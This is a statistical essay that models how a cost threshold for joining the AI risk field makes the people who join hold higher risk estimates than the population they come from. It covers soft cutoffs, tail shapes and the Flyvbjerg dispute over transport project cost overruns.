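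When the cutoff c is above the population centre μ, the shift approaches c − μ as the noise shrinks, rather than zero. This is because anyone who enters must have an estimate above the cutoff, however rare such estimates are. As σ shrinks, a grows, and Pinelis shows that λ(a)/a approaches 1, so the shift σλ approaches σa, which equals c − μ. In the running example this is 1.56 log-odds, so the entrants' average approaches the cutoff of 20% rather than the population centre of 5%.

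Entrants become extremely rare as σ shrinks. At σ = 0.25 they would average about 21%, but only about one person in four billion would enter, or roughly two people in the world. The limit as σ approaches zero is correct, but nobody enters the field in that limit. A large shift in a tiny field is weak evidence about the population's opinions.

If the cutoff is below the centre, the shift goes to zero as the noise shrinks, because nearly everyone enters. With a cutoff of 2% instead of 20%, about 97% of people would enter at σ = 0.5, and they would average 5.2%. At σ = 1.5, about 74% would enter, and they would average 9.3%.

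### When some people's estimates are noisier than others'

So far σ has been the same for everyone. Suppose half the population has σ = 0.5 and half has σ = 2, with the same centre of 5% and cutoff of 20%. Neither half is biased. In the table above, 0.09% of the first half and 22% of the second enter, so over 99% of entrants come from the noisier half.

The entrants' average is 44%, almost the same as it would be without the precise half. Using a single σ for everyone, equal to the whole population's standard deviation of 1.46, would give an average of only about 34%. A few very noisy estimators affect the field more than their effect on the population's overall spread would suggest.

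The 99% figure depends on the far tail of the precise half's normal curve, because the cutoff is more than three standard deviations from the curve's centre. Real opinions may have fatter tails than a normal curve. A smaller difference in noise gives a smaller imbalance. If the two halves had noise of 1 and 2, about 79% of entrants would come from the noisier half.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves the general rule for employers and universities. In its model, two groups of candidates have the same distribution of true quality, but the selector judges one group less precisely. If the selector picks the highest estimates and takes fewer than half of all candidates, the noisier group is over-represented, because larger errors give more of its members very high estimates. Larger errors also give more of them very low estimates,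 so the group is under-represented if the selector takes more than half. At exactly half, both groups are selected at the same rate.

The effect is milder when the cutoff is below the centre. With a cutoff of 2% in the AI example, about 97% of the precise half and 68% of the noisy half would enter, so the noisy half would make up 41% of the entrants and about 92% of the small group who stayed out. With any cutoff below the centre, the noisy half would supply at least a third of the entrants, because at least half of its members would enter even if all of the precise half did.

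People who have studied AI risk presumably have less noisy estimates of it than people who have not. If so, and if the cutoff is above the centre, the field would recruit mainly from those who knew least when they decided to join, though they could learn a great deal afterwards.

This assumes that knowledge affects only the noise in people's estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many of the AI experts it surveyed had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that the least familiar were also the least concerned. This difference in the centres of their estimates could keep uninformed people out of the field even if their estimates were noisy. The survey cannot show whether familiarity caused the concern or concern led people to read about the subject.

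In contrast, a smaller survey of people attending a talk at Harvard found no significant relation between prior familiarity and estimates before the talk (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). But these people had chosen to attend an event about human extinction, and their median estimate was already around 50%. This selection could have hidden a difference between more and less familiar attendees, just as a cutoff makes entrants to a field resemble one another.

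### What would make the noise large or small

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts AI catastrophe, which has few past cases to learn from, with car insurance, where estimates might vary by about 20% depending on the records an insurer uses. For a small risk, a 20% relative difference is about 0.18 log-odds. With noise of that size, almost nobody in a population centred on 5% would have an estimate above 20%.

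People can still look for comparable events, but the results depend heavily on which events they choose. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, found that different ways of choosing and combining these events gave starting probabilities for AI-caused extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That range covers 7.6 log-odds, about five times the noise in the running example. It shows how little the historical record constrains people's estimates, but it does not measure how much people actually differ, because it is the range of answers available to one careful person.

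Feedback normally reduces noise, because forecasters find out when they are wrong, but this fails for rare events. In an example from the essay on policy, one forecaster knows the exact probability of every event, and another is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart reliably with a standard scoring rule. A person could therefore overestimate small risks a hundredfold for a whole career without anyone being able to tell from their record.

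Long chains of judgement add more noise. A person might reason that developers must build sufficiently powerful AI, that the AI must pursue goals nobody intended, that people must fail to notice, and so on. If there are six such steps, each with a probability of 60% given the ones before, the overall probability is about 5%. If the person's estimate of each step is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the six errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the final answer has noise of about 1. General optimism or pessimism can matter more than mistakes about any particular step, because errors in the same direction don't cancel. Someone who says 90% at every step arrives at 53%, while someone who says 40% arrives at 0.4%.

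Vague definitions also widen the spread of answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, an existential catastrophe more broadly, or the permanent loss of human control, and that many experts give no time period. Freitas Groff's comparisons gave probabilities of 5% to 60% for AI controlling the resources that humans control now, far above those for extinction. People are answering different questions, so these differences are not really errors, which breaks the model's first assumption. They still affect entry as errors would if people act on whatever number they have in mind. A more precise survey question would reduce the spread of answers, but it would not change who had already joined.

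All this suggests a large σ, and specialists' opinions do vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that the policy essay describes, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. On a normal curve, that spread implies a σ of about 3, twice the value in the running example. These experts were already a selected group, so their spread does not directly measure σ in the population they came from.

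Shared reading, by contrast, reduces the noise, because people who read the same books and see the same published estimates will tend to give similar answers. The policy essay suggests this could happen with the tournament's published medians. But the estimates may cluster around the wrong value. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people who learn one another's estimates move towards the more common ones, which can make a biased group agree more closely on a wrong estimate. However, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that other experiments found that social influence improved a group's estimates.

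The Harvard survey gives a small example of a shared influence. Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in a talk that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and a moderator then raised objections. Among 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. But the pattern fits the tournament, where months of debate changed few minds. Shared arguments may have most effect on newcomers, and the threshold model depends on people's estimates before entry.

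Suppose a popular book reduced the noise in the running example from 1.5 to 1 but moved the population centre from 5% to 8%, while the true risk stayed at 5%. The entry fraction would hardly change. The entrants' shift, measured from the new centre, would fall by a third, from 2.33 to 1.57 log-odds. But their average would fall only from 35% to 29%, which reduces its distance from the true risk by about 11% in log-odds. Someone who judged the field by its distance from the population would think it had become much more accurate, when most of the narrowing came from the population moving towards the field.

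People could also reduce the noise themselves through shrinkage, which means moving their estimates towards a prior expectation before acting on them.

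## How the shift changes with the height of the cutoff

The cutoff depends on what people give up by entering the field, so employers, funders and public opinion can all move it. A higher cutoff keeps out the people who would have had the lowest estimates in the field, which raises the field's average estimate.

### The rate of change

When only c changes, the standardised cutoff a = (c − μ)/σ changes at the rate 1/σ. The slope of λ is λ(λ − a), so the chain rule gives

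dB/dc = σ · λ(λ − a) · (1/σ) = λ(λ − a)

Counting the people who drop out gives the same result. If the cutoff rises by a small amount dc, the field loses a fraction (λ/σ) · dc of its members, because λ is the hazard rate. Those people were at the cutoff, which is σ(λ − a) below the field's average. Losing them raises the average by that fraction times that gap, or λ(λ − a) · dc. In the running example, the earlier rise in the cutoff from 20% to about 20.24% adds about 0.012 log-odds to the average.

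The expression λ(λ − a) is also the share of the population's variance that the cutoff removes. The rate of change can therefore be written as

dB/dc = 1 − Var[x | x > c]/σ²

The entrants' estimates vary, but less than the population's, so the variance ratio lies between 0 and 1, and so does dB/dc. A higher cutoff therefore always raises the entrants' average, but by less than the cutoff rises. Animal breeders tabulate dB/dc as k, which is 0.863 when a breeder keeps the top 5% of a herd, according to Dekkers, in *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance*. In a field that takes the top 5% of a population, a small rise in the cutoff would raise the entrants' average by about 86% of that rise.

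The rate at which B rises with the cutoff, dB/dc, depends on how high the cutoff already is. Liu, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fast algorithms for learning a Gaussian under halfspace truncation with optimal sample complexity* that the variance left after truncation shrinks steadily as the truncation becomes more severe. Their result is for values below a cutoff, the mirror image of the case here, so dB/dc climbs steadily from near 0 towards 1 as the cutoff rises. When the cutoff is very low, hardly anyone is near it, so moving it changes the entrants' average little. When it is very high, nearly all the entrants are just above it, so their average moves almost as much as the cutoff does.

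### The running example at four cutoffs

The table keeps the population centre at 5% and the noise at 1.5. The second column uses the earlier comparison of two jobs, in which a year of risk work would be worth £100,000 to someone certain of catastrophe.

| Cutoff | Other job's advantage | Entry fraction | Shift (log-odds) | Entrants' average | dB/dc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £5,000 | 50% | 1.20 | 15% | 0.64 |
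| 10% | £10,000 | 31% | 1.71 | 23% | 0.73 |
| 20% | £20,000 | 15% | 2.33 | 35% | 0.81 |
| 50% | £50,000 | 2.5% | 3.51 | 64% | 0.88 |

Even in the first row, where half the population enters, the field's average is about three times the true risk, so the selection effect can matter in a field that is neither small nor eccentric. The effect fades once the cutoff is well below the centre. With a cutoff of 1%, about 86% of people enter, their risk estimates average 7%, and dB/dc is only 0.34.

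The average always rises by less than the cutoff in log-odds, but not always in percentage points. Between the first two rows, the cutoff rises by 5 percentage points and the average by about 8. In log-odds, the cutoff rises by 0.75 and the average by 0.51.

### The far tail

At high cutoffs the results depend on how a normal curve falls away from its centre. The curve is nearly flat at the top and falls proportionally faster further out. In the running example, it drops to half its peak height over 1.77 log-odds, between the population centre of 5% and an estimate of about 24%. Starting from 50%, its height halves within 0.49 log-odds, at an estimate of 62%.

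The formula for the curve gives the general pattern. Compare its height at a distance d above the cutoff with its height at the cutoff itself:

height at c + d / height at c = e^(−(c − μ)d/σ²) · e^(−d²/(2σ²))

When the cutoff is far above the centre, the first factor has almost vanished before d is large enough for the second to matter. What remains is close to an exponential curve, which falls by the same proportion over each equal step. An exponential curve with this rate of decay has an average distance above the cutoff of

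σ²/(c − μ)

This equals σ/a, the earlier ceiling on the true distance. Liu and colleagues show that the skewness of a truncated normal distribution, a measure of its lopsidedness, approaches 2 in absolute value as the truncation becomes extreme. An exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, so this is another sign that the tail becomes exponential.

The approximation is poor at moderate cutoffs. At a cutoff of 20%, it gives a distance of 1.44 log-odds, when the true distance is 0.78. At 50% the figures are 0.76 and 0.57, and at 80% they are 0.52 and 0.44. But the true distance shrinks as the cutoff rises, and the members of a very selective field cluster just above its cutoff. With a cutoff of 80%, about one person in 500 would enter, and the entrants would average 86%. Someone who knew only that average could estimate the cutoff well but would learn little about the population.

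This clustering also limits how much extra selectivity can raise the entrants' average. If a slightly higher cutoff removes 1% of the entrants, the average of those who remain rises by 1% of the distance between the average and the cutoff. As that distance shrinks, each further 1% cut raises the average by less. The values of λ in Groen Kennisnet's *From selected proportion to selection intensity* show how slowly the shift grows.

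| Entry fraction (q) | λ | √(2 ln(1/q)) | Entrants' average in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.755 | 2.15 | 42% |
| 1% | 2.665 | 3.03 | 74% |
| 0.1% | 3.367 | 3.72 | 89% |
| 0.01% | 3.960 | 4.29 | 95% |

If the cutoff rises so that 0.1% enter the field instead of 1%, the field shrinks tenfold but λ rises by only about a quarter. In the running example, this adds 1.05 log-odds to the shift, while going from 10% to 1% adds 1.37.

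The third column is a rough guide to this growth. Far out in the tail, q is close to φ(a)/a. Taking logarithms gives

ln(1/q) ≈ a²/2 + ln a + 0.92

The a²/2 term eventually outgrows the others, so a is roughly √(2 ln(1/q)), and λ is only slightly larger than a. Liu and colleagues show that ln(1/q) lies between a²/2 and 2a² whenever a is at least 2. Using √(2 ln(1/q)) to estimate λ always gives too high a value, by about 0.35 in the lower rows of the table, but it gets the steps between rows almost right. For the step from 1% to 0.1%, it gives 0.68, and the true figure is 0.70.

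All this relies on the normal curve's thin tail, and a distribution with a fatter tail can behave very differently.

### What makes a cutoff high or low

In the entry rule p > D/V, the other job's advantage D includes social standing as well as pay, both measured in pounds. Someone whose colleagues would think them a crank for worrying about AI might give up £10,000 a year to avoid that. If the risk job also pays £10,000 less, then D is £20,000 and the cutoff is 20%.

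The effect of scarce jobs depends on who gets them. Suppose 150 people in 1,000 are willing to enter but there are only 50 jobs. If the jobs go to the 50 most worried people, the effective cutoff rises from 20% to 38% and the field's average estimate rises from 35% to 54%. If employers choose on skill, and skill is unrelated to people's estimates, the average stays at 35%. A low acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of a high cutoff.

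Scarcity can still raise the cutoff by putting people off applying. Say that applying for a one-year job costs someone £5,000 in unpaid preparation, and that one applicant in four succeeds. With V at £100,000 and D at £20,000, applying is worthwhile if

¼ · (£100,000 · p − £20,000) > £5,000

which requires p to be above 40%. If every applicant got a job, the figure would be 25%. Here the employers pay no attention to anyone's opinions, and the field still ends up with more worried people, because only they think such long odds worth taking.

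### When a field becomes better paid and more respectable

Now suppose the social cost disappears because well-known scientists start to discuss the risk in public and nobody is embarrassed to work on it any more. D falls from £20,000 to £10,000, and the cutoff falls from 20% to 10%. A pay rise of £10,000 would have the same effect.

The number of people in the field rises from about 150 to about 310 out of every 1,000. The original members still average 35%. The 160 newcomers have estimates between 10% and 20% and average 14%. The field's average falls to 23%, although nobody has changed their mind and no new evidence about the risk has appeared. A journalist comparing surveys from before and after might report that experts were becoming less worried.

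The average among people outside the field also falls, from 3.4% to 2.4%. The newcomers had the highest estimates in the group they left and the lowest in the group they joined, so both averages fall while the average of the whole population stays the same.

Economists know this pattern from wages. In Roy's model of occupational choice, if the people in an occupation are better at it than average, a rise in its pay draws in less able people, which lowers the average skill and widens the spread. *The Roy Model and the Generalized Roy Model* (Heckman 2021) shows this with the same function λ. The spread widens in the AI example too, where the standard deviation of the entrants' estimates rises from 0.66 to 0.78, so people in a growing field would disagree more as well as worry less on average. The comparison does not require a normal curve, because *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* (Honore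 and Heckman 1990) found that most of the model's major implications hold for a wider class of distributions.

Roy's model also allows the opposite result. An occupation can attract people who are worse at it than average, if those who are best at it are even better at something else. Higher pay then attracts more skilled people and raises the average skill. Heckman notes that Mulligan and Rubinstein (2008) used this mechanism to attribute rising wages among women to selection. This reversal can't happen in the threshold model, because the estimate a survey would measure is the same one that decides who enters.

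The prediction may not fit a real field, because it assumes that higher pay attracts people only by lowering the level of concern at which the job becomes worthwhile. It also leaves out any difference between the cutoffs for entering and leaving, which could keep people in the field after pay falls again.

### A lower cutoff or a more worried population

A field can also grow because people in general become more worried. In the model, μ rises while the cutoff stays fixed, so more people are above it.

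Suppose everyone's odds rise by a factor of 2.25, which adds 0.81 to each person's log-odds and moves the population centre from 5% to 10.6%, while the cutoff stays at 20%. Anyone whose estimate was above 10% now has an estimate above 20% and enters. The same people would have entered if opinions had stayed the same and the cutoff had fallen to 10%, so the size of the field is not enough to determine which change occurred.

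| | Before | Cutoff falls to 10% | Population centre rises to 10.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fraction | 15% | 31% | 31% |
| Original members' average | 35% | 35% | 55% |
| Newcomers' average | – | 14% | 27% |
| Whole field's average | 35% | 23% | 40% |
| Outsiders' average | 3.4% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| Standard deviation in the field (log-odds) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Several other measurements fail for the same reason. The spread within the field is the same in the last two columns, and the gap between original members and newcomers is 1.21 log-odds in both, so finding more worry among the longest-serving members would not settle the question. The shape of the distribution would not help either. Liu and colleagues show that the skewness of a truncated sample is enough to identify the standardised cutoff, but that cutoff, a, is 0.50 in both cases.

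The field's average moves in opposite directions in the two cases, but it is a weak signal of changes in opinion. Greene derives the effect of moving the population's mean while the truncation point stays fixed, which in this report's notation is 1 − λ(λ − a). In the running example that is 0.19, compared with 0.81 for moving the cutoff. If everyone's log-odds rise slightly, the field's average rises by about a fifth as much, because newcomers at the bottom of the field's range offset most of the increase. In the table, a change that more than doubles everybody's odds raises the field's average by only five percentage points.

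The two changes can also happen together, for example if public statements by respected scientists make the work more acceptable and persuade people that the risk is higher. If the cutoff fell from 20% to 18% while the population centre rose from 5% to 7.7%, the field would grow from 15% of the population to 26%, but its average would stay at 35%. Someone who followed only that average would see no change in opinion, although the typical person's odds had risen by more than half.

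Surveying the same people twice would distinguish between the explanations, because individual estimates change under only one of them. Surveying the wider population would also distinguish between them, by measuring μ directly. Neither survey would establish whether a rise in μ came from better evidence or more effective persuasion. If the population had simply grown, for instance because more students were training in computer science, the field would have grown with it without any change in the averages.

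## Soft cutoffs and estimates that are not normal

The model so far assumes that everyone with an estimate of 21% enters the field and everyone with an estimate of 19% stays out. Personal factors such as skill, taste, money and friends also affect who enters, which softens the cutoff and usually makes the entrants' shift smaller.

### Adding personal factors

Write t for the combined effect of someone's personal factors on entry, measured in log-odds so that it can be added to the private estimate. The person enters if

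x + t > c

Suppose that t is independent of x and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Each person's cutoff is c − t, so someone with a positive t, who finds the work attractive for other reasons, enters at a lower estimate. A soft cutoff is therefore equivalent to a hard one that differs from person to person. Statistics has a similar term, "soft-threshold sampling". Lang's *Selection-bias-adjusted inference for the bivariate normal distribution under soft-threshold sampling* studies data that this kind of selection has made unrepresentative.

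The sum x + t is also normal, with standard deviation √(σ² + τ²). The standardised cutoff becomes

a′ = (c − μ)/√(σ² + τ²)

and the correlation between a person's estimate and the sum that decides entry is

ρ = σ/√(σ² + τ²)

The entrants' average follows from a step that Sørensen (2022), in *Truncation, Censoring, and Selectivity*, uses for regressions. Let v be the sum x + t in standardised form, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any estimate then splits into two parts:

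x − μ = ρσv + e

The remainder e has mean zero and variance σ²(1 − ρ²), and it is independent of v. Entry depends only on v, so among entrants v averages λ(a′) and e still averages zero. This gives

B = ρσλ(a′)

The cutoff reduces the variance of v from 1 to 1 − λ(λ − a′), where λ is short for λ(a′), and does not affect e. Adding the variances of the two parts gives

Var[x | enters] = σ²[1 − ρ²λ(λ − a′)]

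If τ is zero, ρ is 1 and both formulas reduce to those for a hard cutoff. The table shows the results of both formulas for the running example, with the cutoff adjusted to keep the share of people who enter at 15%.

| Personal factors (τ) | ρ | Cutoff | Shift | Entrants' average | Standard deviation of entrants' estimates | Entrants with estimates below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 2.33 | 35% | 0.66 | none |
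| 1.5 | 0.71 | 32% | 1.65 | 22% | 1.16 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 63% | 1.04 | 13% | 1.37 | 22% |
| 6 | 0.24 | 97% | 0.57 | 8% | 1.46 | 35% |

With τ = 3, personal factors vary twice as much as estimates, and about two thirds of people have personal cutoffs between 8% and 97%. The chance of entering is about 4% for someone who puts the risk at 1%, 12% for someone at 5%, and 43% for someone at 50%. The shift falls by more than half, from 2.33 to 1.04. If the median cutoff stayed at 20%, about 32% of people would enter and their average estimate would be only 10%.

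A soft cutoff, unlike a hard one, allows some people with estimates below it to enter the field, because they have other reasons to join. In a similar example from Greene, a survey of people with a net worth of at least $500,000 would probably overstate the typical American's income but could still include people with quite low incomes. With τ = 3, about two thirds of the entrants put the risk below 20%, and more than one in five put it below the population centre. A few sceptics in the field are therefore not evidence against a selection effect, though they rule out a strictly hard cutoff.

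Entrants also agree much less under the softer cutoff. Their estimates have a standard deviation of 1.37, close to the population's 1.5, so a field could be visibly divided over the risk even if its average estimate was well above the population's.

### When the shift vanishes or reverses

The shift approaches zero as τ grows, because the estimate then has almost no influence on who enters. But τ would have to be very large for the shift to be near zero, because doubling τ only roughly halves the shift when the entry fraction is fixed and τ is well above σ.

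The shift can also vanish if the personal factors are correlated with the estimates. Let κ be that correlation. The correlation between the estimate and the sum becomes

ρ = (σ + κτ)/√(σ² + τ² + 2κστ)

and the shift is still ρσλ(a′). It is zero when κ = −σ/τ and negative when κ is lower still, which is possible only if personal factors vary more than estimates do. Suppose that skilled programmers can most easily find jobs in AI risk, and also tend to be less worried than other people. With τ = 3, a correlation of −0.5 would cancel the shift. At −0.7, with 15% still entering, the entrants would average 2.7%, and a survey of the field would understate the population's concern.

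A positive correlation has the opposite effect. Friends who work on AI risk can make it easier to find a job in the field and can also persuade someone that the risk is high. With a correlation of +0.5, the entrants' average would be 24%, compared with 13% when the personal factors are independent. Some of the shift would remain even if nobody considered the risk when choosing a job. Entry would then depend only on t, which would still be correlated with the estimates, and the entrants would average about 15%. Asking people why they joined is therefore not enough to rule out selection.

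In some real data the relevant correlation is estimated to be close to zero. Greene analyses 753 married women, of whom 428 had paid jobs, to see whether looking only at the wages of employed women distorts the estimated effect of education on pay. The estimated correlation between the unmeasured influences on working and on wages was between 0.03 and 0.05, and correcting for selection hardly changed the estimated effect of education. But one of these correlation estimates had a standard error of 0.18, so a moderate correlation in either direction was still possible.

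### Estimates of any shape

A general formula gives the shift for estimates of any shape. Let π(x) be the share of people with estimate x who enter, whatever their reasons. The entrants' average is the average of xπ(x) across the population, divided by the entry fraction q. Subtracting μ gives

B = Cov(x, π(x))/q

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. In the opening example with ten people, π was 1 for the three who joined and 0 for the other seven. The covariance was 2.1 percentage points, and dividing by 0.3 gives the 7 points by which the joiners exceeded the overall average.

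If π(x) never falls as x rises, the covariance cannot be negative. Of any two people picked at random, the one with the higher estimate is at least as likely to enter, so the difference in their estimates times the difference in their entry chances is never negative. The covariance is half the average of that product. The argument fails if entry becomes less likely at very high estimates, for example because people who think the problem is hopeless stay out.

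The same formula limits the shift. A person either enters or does not, and the standard deviation of that outcome is √(q(1 − q)). Since a correlation cannot exceed 1,

B ≤ σ√((1 − q)/q)

With noise of 1.5 and 15% of people entering, the shift cannot exceed 3.57 log-odds, whatever the distribution of estimates or the entry rule. The entrants' average could then be at most 65%, and only if the population held just two distinct estimates.

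Raising a hard cutoff never lowers the average estimate among people who enter, for any distribution of estimates with a finite mean (Bogso, 2015). With a soft cutoff, the effect depends on how the personal factors are distributed. If they are normal and independent of the estimates, a higher cutoff always raises the average, because it reduces the chance of entry proportionally more for people with low estimates.

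Other personal factors can reverse this. Suppose that 1% of the population would work on AI risk whatever they believed, perhaps because they love the technical problems, and that their estimates are distributed like everyone else's. The other 99% face a hard cutoff. As the cutoff rises from 20% to 50%, the field's average rises from 32% to 39%. At a cutoff of 80%, the average drops to 10%, because so few others enter that the enthusiasts make up most of the field.

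### Light and heavy tails

The size of the shift depends on the shape of the distribution, especially when the cutoff is far from the centre. Economists have the same problem because their standard correction for selected samples assumes normal errors. *Heckman selection* (2024) allows for heavy tails and unusual observations by replacing the normal curve with a contaminated normal, a mixture in which a minority of cases come from a wider normal curve.

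One way to compare the shapes of distributions is by how far the average entrant lies above a hard cutoff. Insurers use this quantity, the mean excess, to describe how far large losses exceed a threshold. For a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, in which every value is equally likely, the mean excess over a cutoff c is (1 − c)/2 (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2004, *Log-concave Probability and its Applications*). It shrinks as the cutoff rises toward the highest possible value. For an exponential distribution, the mean excess is the same at every cutoff.

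For a power law, the mean excess grows in proportion to the threshold u. The share of values above u is proportional to u^(−α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) gives the mean excess as u/(α − 1), provided α is above 1. If incomes followed a power law with α = 2, people earning over £100,000 would average £200,000, and people earning over £1 million would average £2 million.

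Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, give one formula that covers all three cases:

mean excess = (β + ξu)/(1 − ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ describes the tail. The uniform distribution has ξ = −1, the exponential has ξ = 0, and power laws with a finite mean have ξ between 0 and 1. If ξ is 1 or more, the average above the cutoff is infinite, so the entrants' shift has no meaning.

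Bagnoli and Bergstrom prove that the mean excess cannot grow as the threshold rises if the logarithm of the distribution's density never bends upwards. This covers the normal, uniform and exponential distributions, and the logistic, which is bell-shaped with exponential tails.

The next table compares four symmetrical populations, all with a centre of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 log-odds. The double exponential falls exponentially on both sides of its centre. The power-law example is a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve but has α = 3 in its tails.

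| Distribution of estimates | Mean excess at a 20% cutoff | At 50% | At 80% | Shift if 15% enter | Shift if 1% enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.52 | nobody enters | nobody enters | 2.21 | 2.57 |
| Normal | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 2.33 | 4.00 |
| Double exponential | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 2.34 | 5.21 |
| Power law | 1.15 | 1.69 | 2.32 | 2.09 | 6.06 |

When 15% of people enter, the shape of the distribution hardly matters, which is reassuring for the running example. The four shifts are within about 0.25 of one another, and the power law has the smallest despite its heavy tail. When only 1% enter, the shift is more than twice as large for the power law as for the uniform distribution, and the entrants' average ranges from 41% to 96%.

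Several earlier results therefore depend on the shape of the tail. When the cutoff rises, the field's average rises by less than the cutoff in a normal population, by the same amount with an exponential tail, and by more with a power law. The findings that entrants cluster just above a high cutoff and agree with one another also fail for a power law. At a 20% cutoff, the power-law entrants have a standard deviation of 1.8 log-odds, compared with 1.5 in their population, because a few of them hold extreme views.

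The tail also changes the effect of noise when the cutoff is fixed. At a cutoff of 80%, doubling the noise from 1.5 to 3 raises the shift by 19% in the normal population but only 6% in the power-law one. Far out in a power-law tail, extra noise brings in more people but barely changes their average.

The shape of the upper tail would be hard to identify from a survey. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* describes a test with 500 values drawn from a lognormal distribution, whose logarithms follow a normal curve. On two standard plots, the largest 118 values looked convincingly like a power law. Telling the two distributions apart by their mean excess took more than 10,000 observations on average. A survey of a few hundred people is therefore weak evidence about the far tail. The shape of that tail matters most for very selective fields and makes little difference for a field that takes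 15% of its population.

### Cost overruns and the dispute with Flyvbjerg

Transport planners have argued over a similar selection effect. Large road and rail projects tend to cost more and bring smaller benefits than forecast. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and his colleagues attributed this to deliberate misrepresentation by their promoters. Flyvbjerg argued in 2009 that honest mistakes would produce errors spread more evenly around zero.

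Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) reply in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that honest errors would look one-sided among the projects that get built, because governments prefer projects with low forecast costs and high forecast benefits, and some of those forecasts are favourable only by mistake. They first illustrate this with projects that all have the same true payoff, which is the threshold model with projects in place of people.

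Their full model allows true payoffs to differ and assumes no normal curve. Each project has a true payoff and a noisy forecast of it, and the forecast errors average zero across all proposals. A higher forecast makes selection more likely, but other random factors can also play a part, so the cutoff can be soft. They state four propositions:

1. Among selected projects, forecasts exceed true payoffs on average.
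2. A higher cutoff makes this bias larger.
3. If the forecast equals the true payoff plus an independent error, the bias is smaller for selected projects with higher true payoffs.
4. If better projects tend to get higher forecasts, selected projects have higher true payoffs on average than projects chosen at random, and the gain grows as the cutoff rises.

The propositions need stronger conditions than the paper states. The proof of the first two shows that the expected error rises with the cutoff when a project's true payoff and the other random factors are held fixed. But a higher cutoff also changes which kinds of project get through, and the proof does not account for this.

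The first proposition holds if errors average zero at each level of true payoff, so that forecasts for very good projects are as accurate on average as forecasts for poor ones. Errors that average zero only across all proposals are not enough. A forecaster who moved every noisy estimate towards the average by exactly the right amount would meet this weaker condition, yet the selected projects would show no bias.

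The second proposition can fail even then, for the same reason that a few enthusiasts could reverse the effect of a higher cutoff on a field. Suppose that forecast errors are normal, most projects are equally good, and one in a hundred is better by ten standard deviations of the error. Raising the cutoff from one to two standard deviations above the ordinary projects' payoff increases the bias from 1.4 to 1.6 standard deviations. Raising it to three reduces the bias to 0.4, because most of the selected projects are then outstanding ones, which pass the cutoff without a lucky error.

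The third proposition holds for a hard cutoff but has the same gap for a soft one. The first half of the fourth proposition is sound, but the second half can fail if forecast errors have heavier tails than true payoffs, because the very highest forecasts are then mostly mistakes. None of these problems arises if the true payoffs, errors and other factors are normal and independent.

Selection is worthwhile here because projects differ in true payoff. A government that picks projects by their forecasts gets projects that fall short of those forecasts but are still better than a lottery would give it. Selection brings no such gain in the threshold model, because there is only one true risk. In the normal case, variation in true payoffs reduces the bias just as personal factors reduce the entrants' shift, and the soft-cutoff formula applies with τ as the standard deviation of true payoffs.

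Eliasson and Fosgerau tested how large the bias could be, using 461 road and rail proposals shortlisted for Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated each proposal's official cost and benefit as the truth, multiplied both by random errors, and selected the 100 proposals with the highest apparent ratio of benefits to costs. The bias was roughly proportional to the noise. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, or about 30%, led to average errors of about 15% in the selected proposals' costs and benefits. A standard deviation of 0.5 led to average errors of around 30%.

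The bias also grew as selection became stricter. They copied the list ten times to make a pool of 4,610 proposals, set the standard deviation to 0.4 and varied the share selected. When they selected 10%, costs were underestimated by almost 40% and benefits overestimated by almost 30%. In another set of simulations, the bias increased when they made the proposals more alike in true cost and benefit, as the soft-cutoff formula predicts for a smaller τ.

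These figures are comparable to the average cost overruns of 0% to 50% in 21 studies they cite. Honest errors could therefore produce overruns of the observed size. But they assumed the amount of noise. They had no set of forecasts and outcomes that included rejected projects, whose true costs could never have been observed.

Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception. Similarly, a high average estimate in the AI risk field would not show that its members were exaggerating, and the selection effect would not show that they were being honest.

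Their explanation also requires forecasts to influence which projects go ahead. Some studies they cite found that the benefit-cost ratio affected decisions, while others found little or no effect. They answer that money is scarce, so forecast costs almost always matter, and that planners drop many ideas before anyone publishes a forecast. The second point is plausible but hard to check, because discarded ideas leave few records. If forecasts had no influence, ρ would be zero, and selection could not explain any of the overruns.

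## How much of the shift is error

The entrants' shift compares people in the field with the population they came from, and both groups could be wrong. To compare the field with the true risk, add the population's own error:

entrants' average − θ = (μ − θ) + B

In the basic model μ − θ is zero, so the whole shift of 2.33 log-odds in the running example is error.

If the true risk is 30% and everyone's opinion stays the same, the population centre of 5% is too low by 2.10 log-odds, and the shift of 2.33 leaves the entrants too high by 0.24. The entrants overstate the odds by a factor of about 1.3, while the population understates them by a factor of about 8. The field is much closer to the truth than the population, although nobody in it has special knowledge. If the true risk were 50%, even the entrants would be too low, by 0.61.

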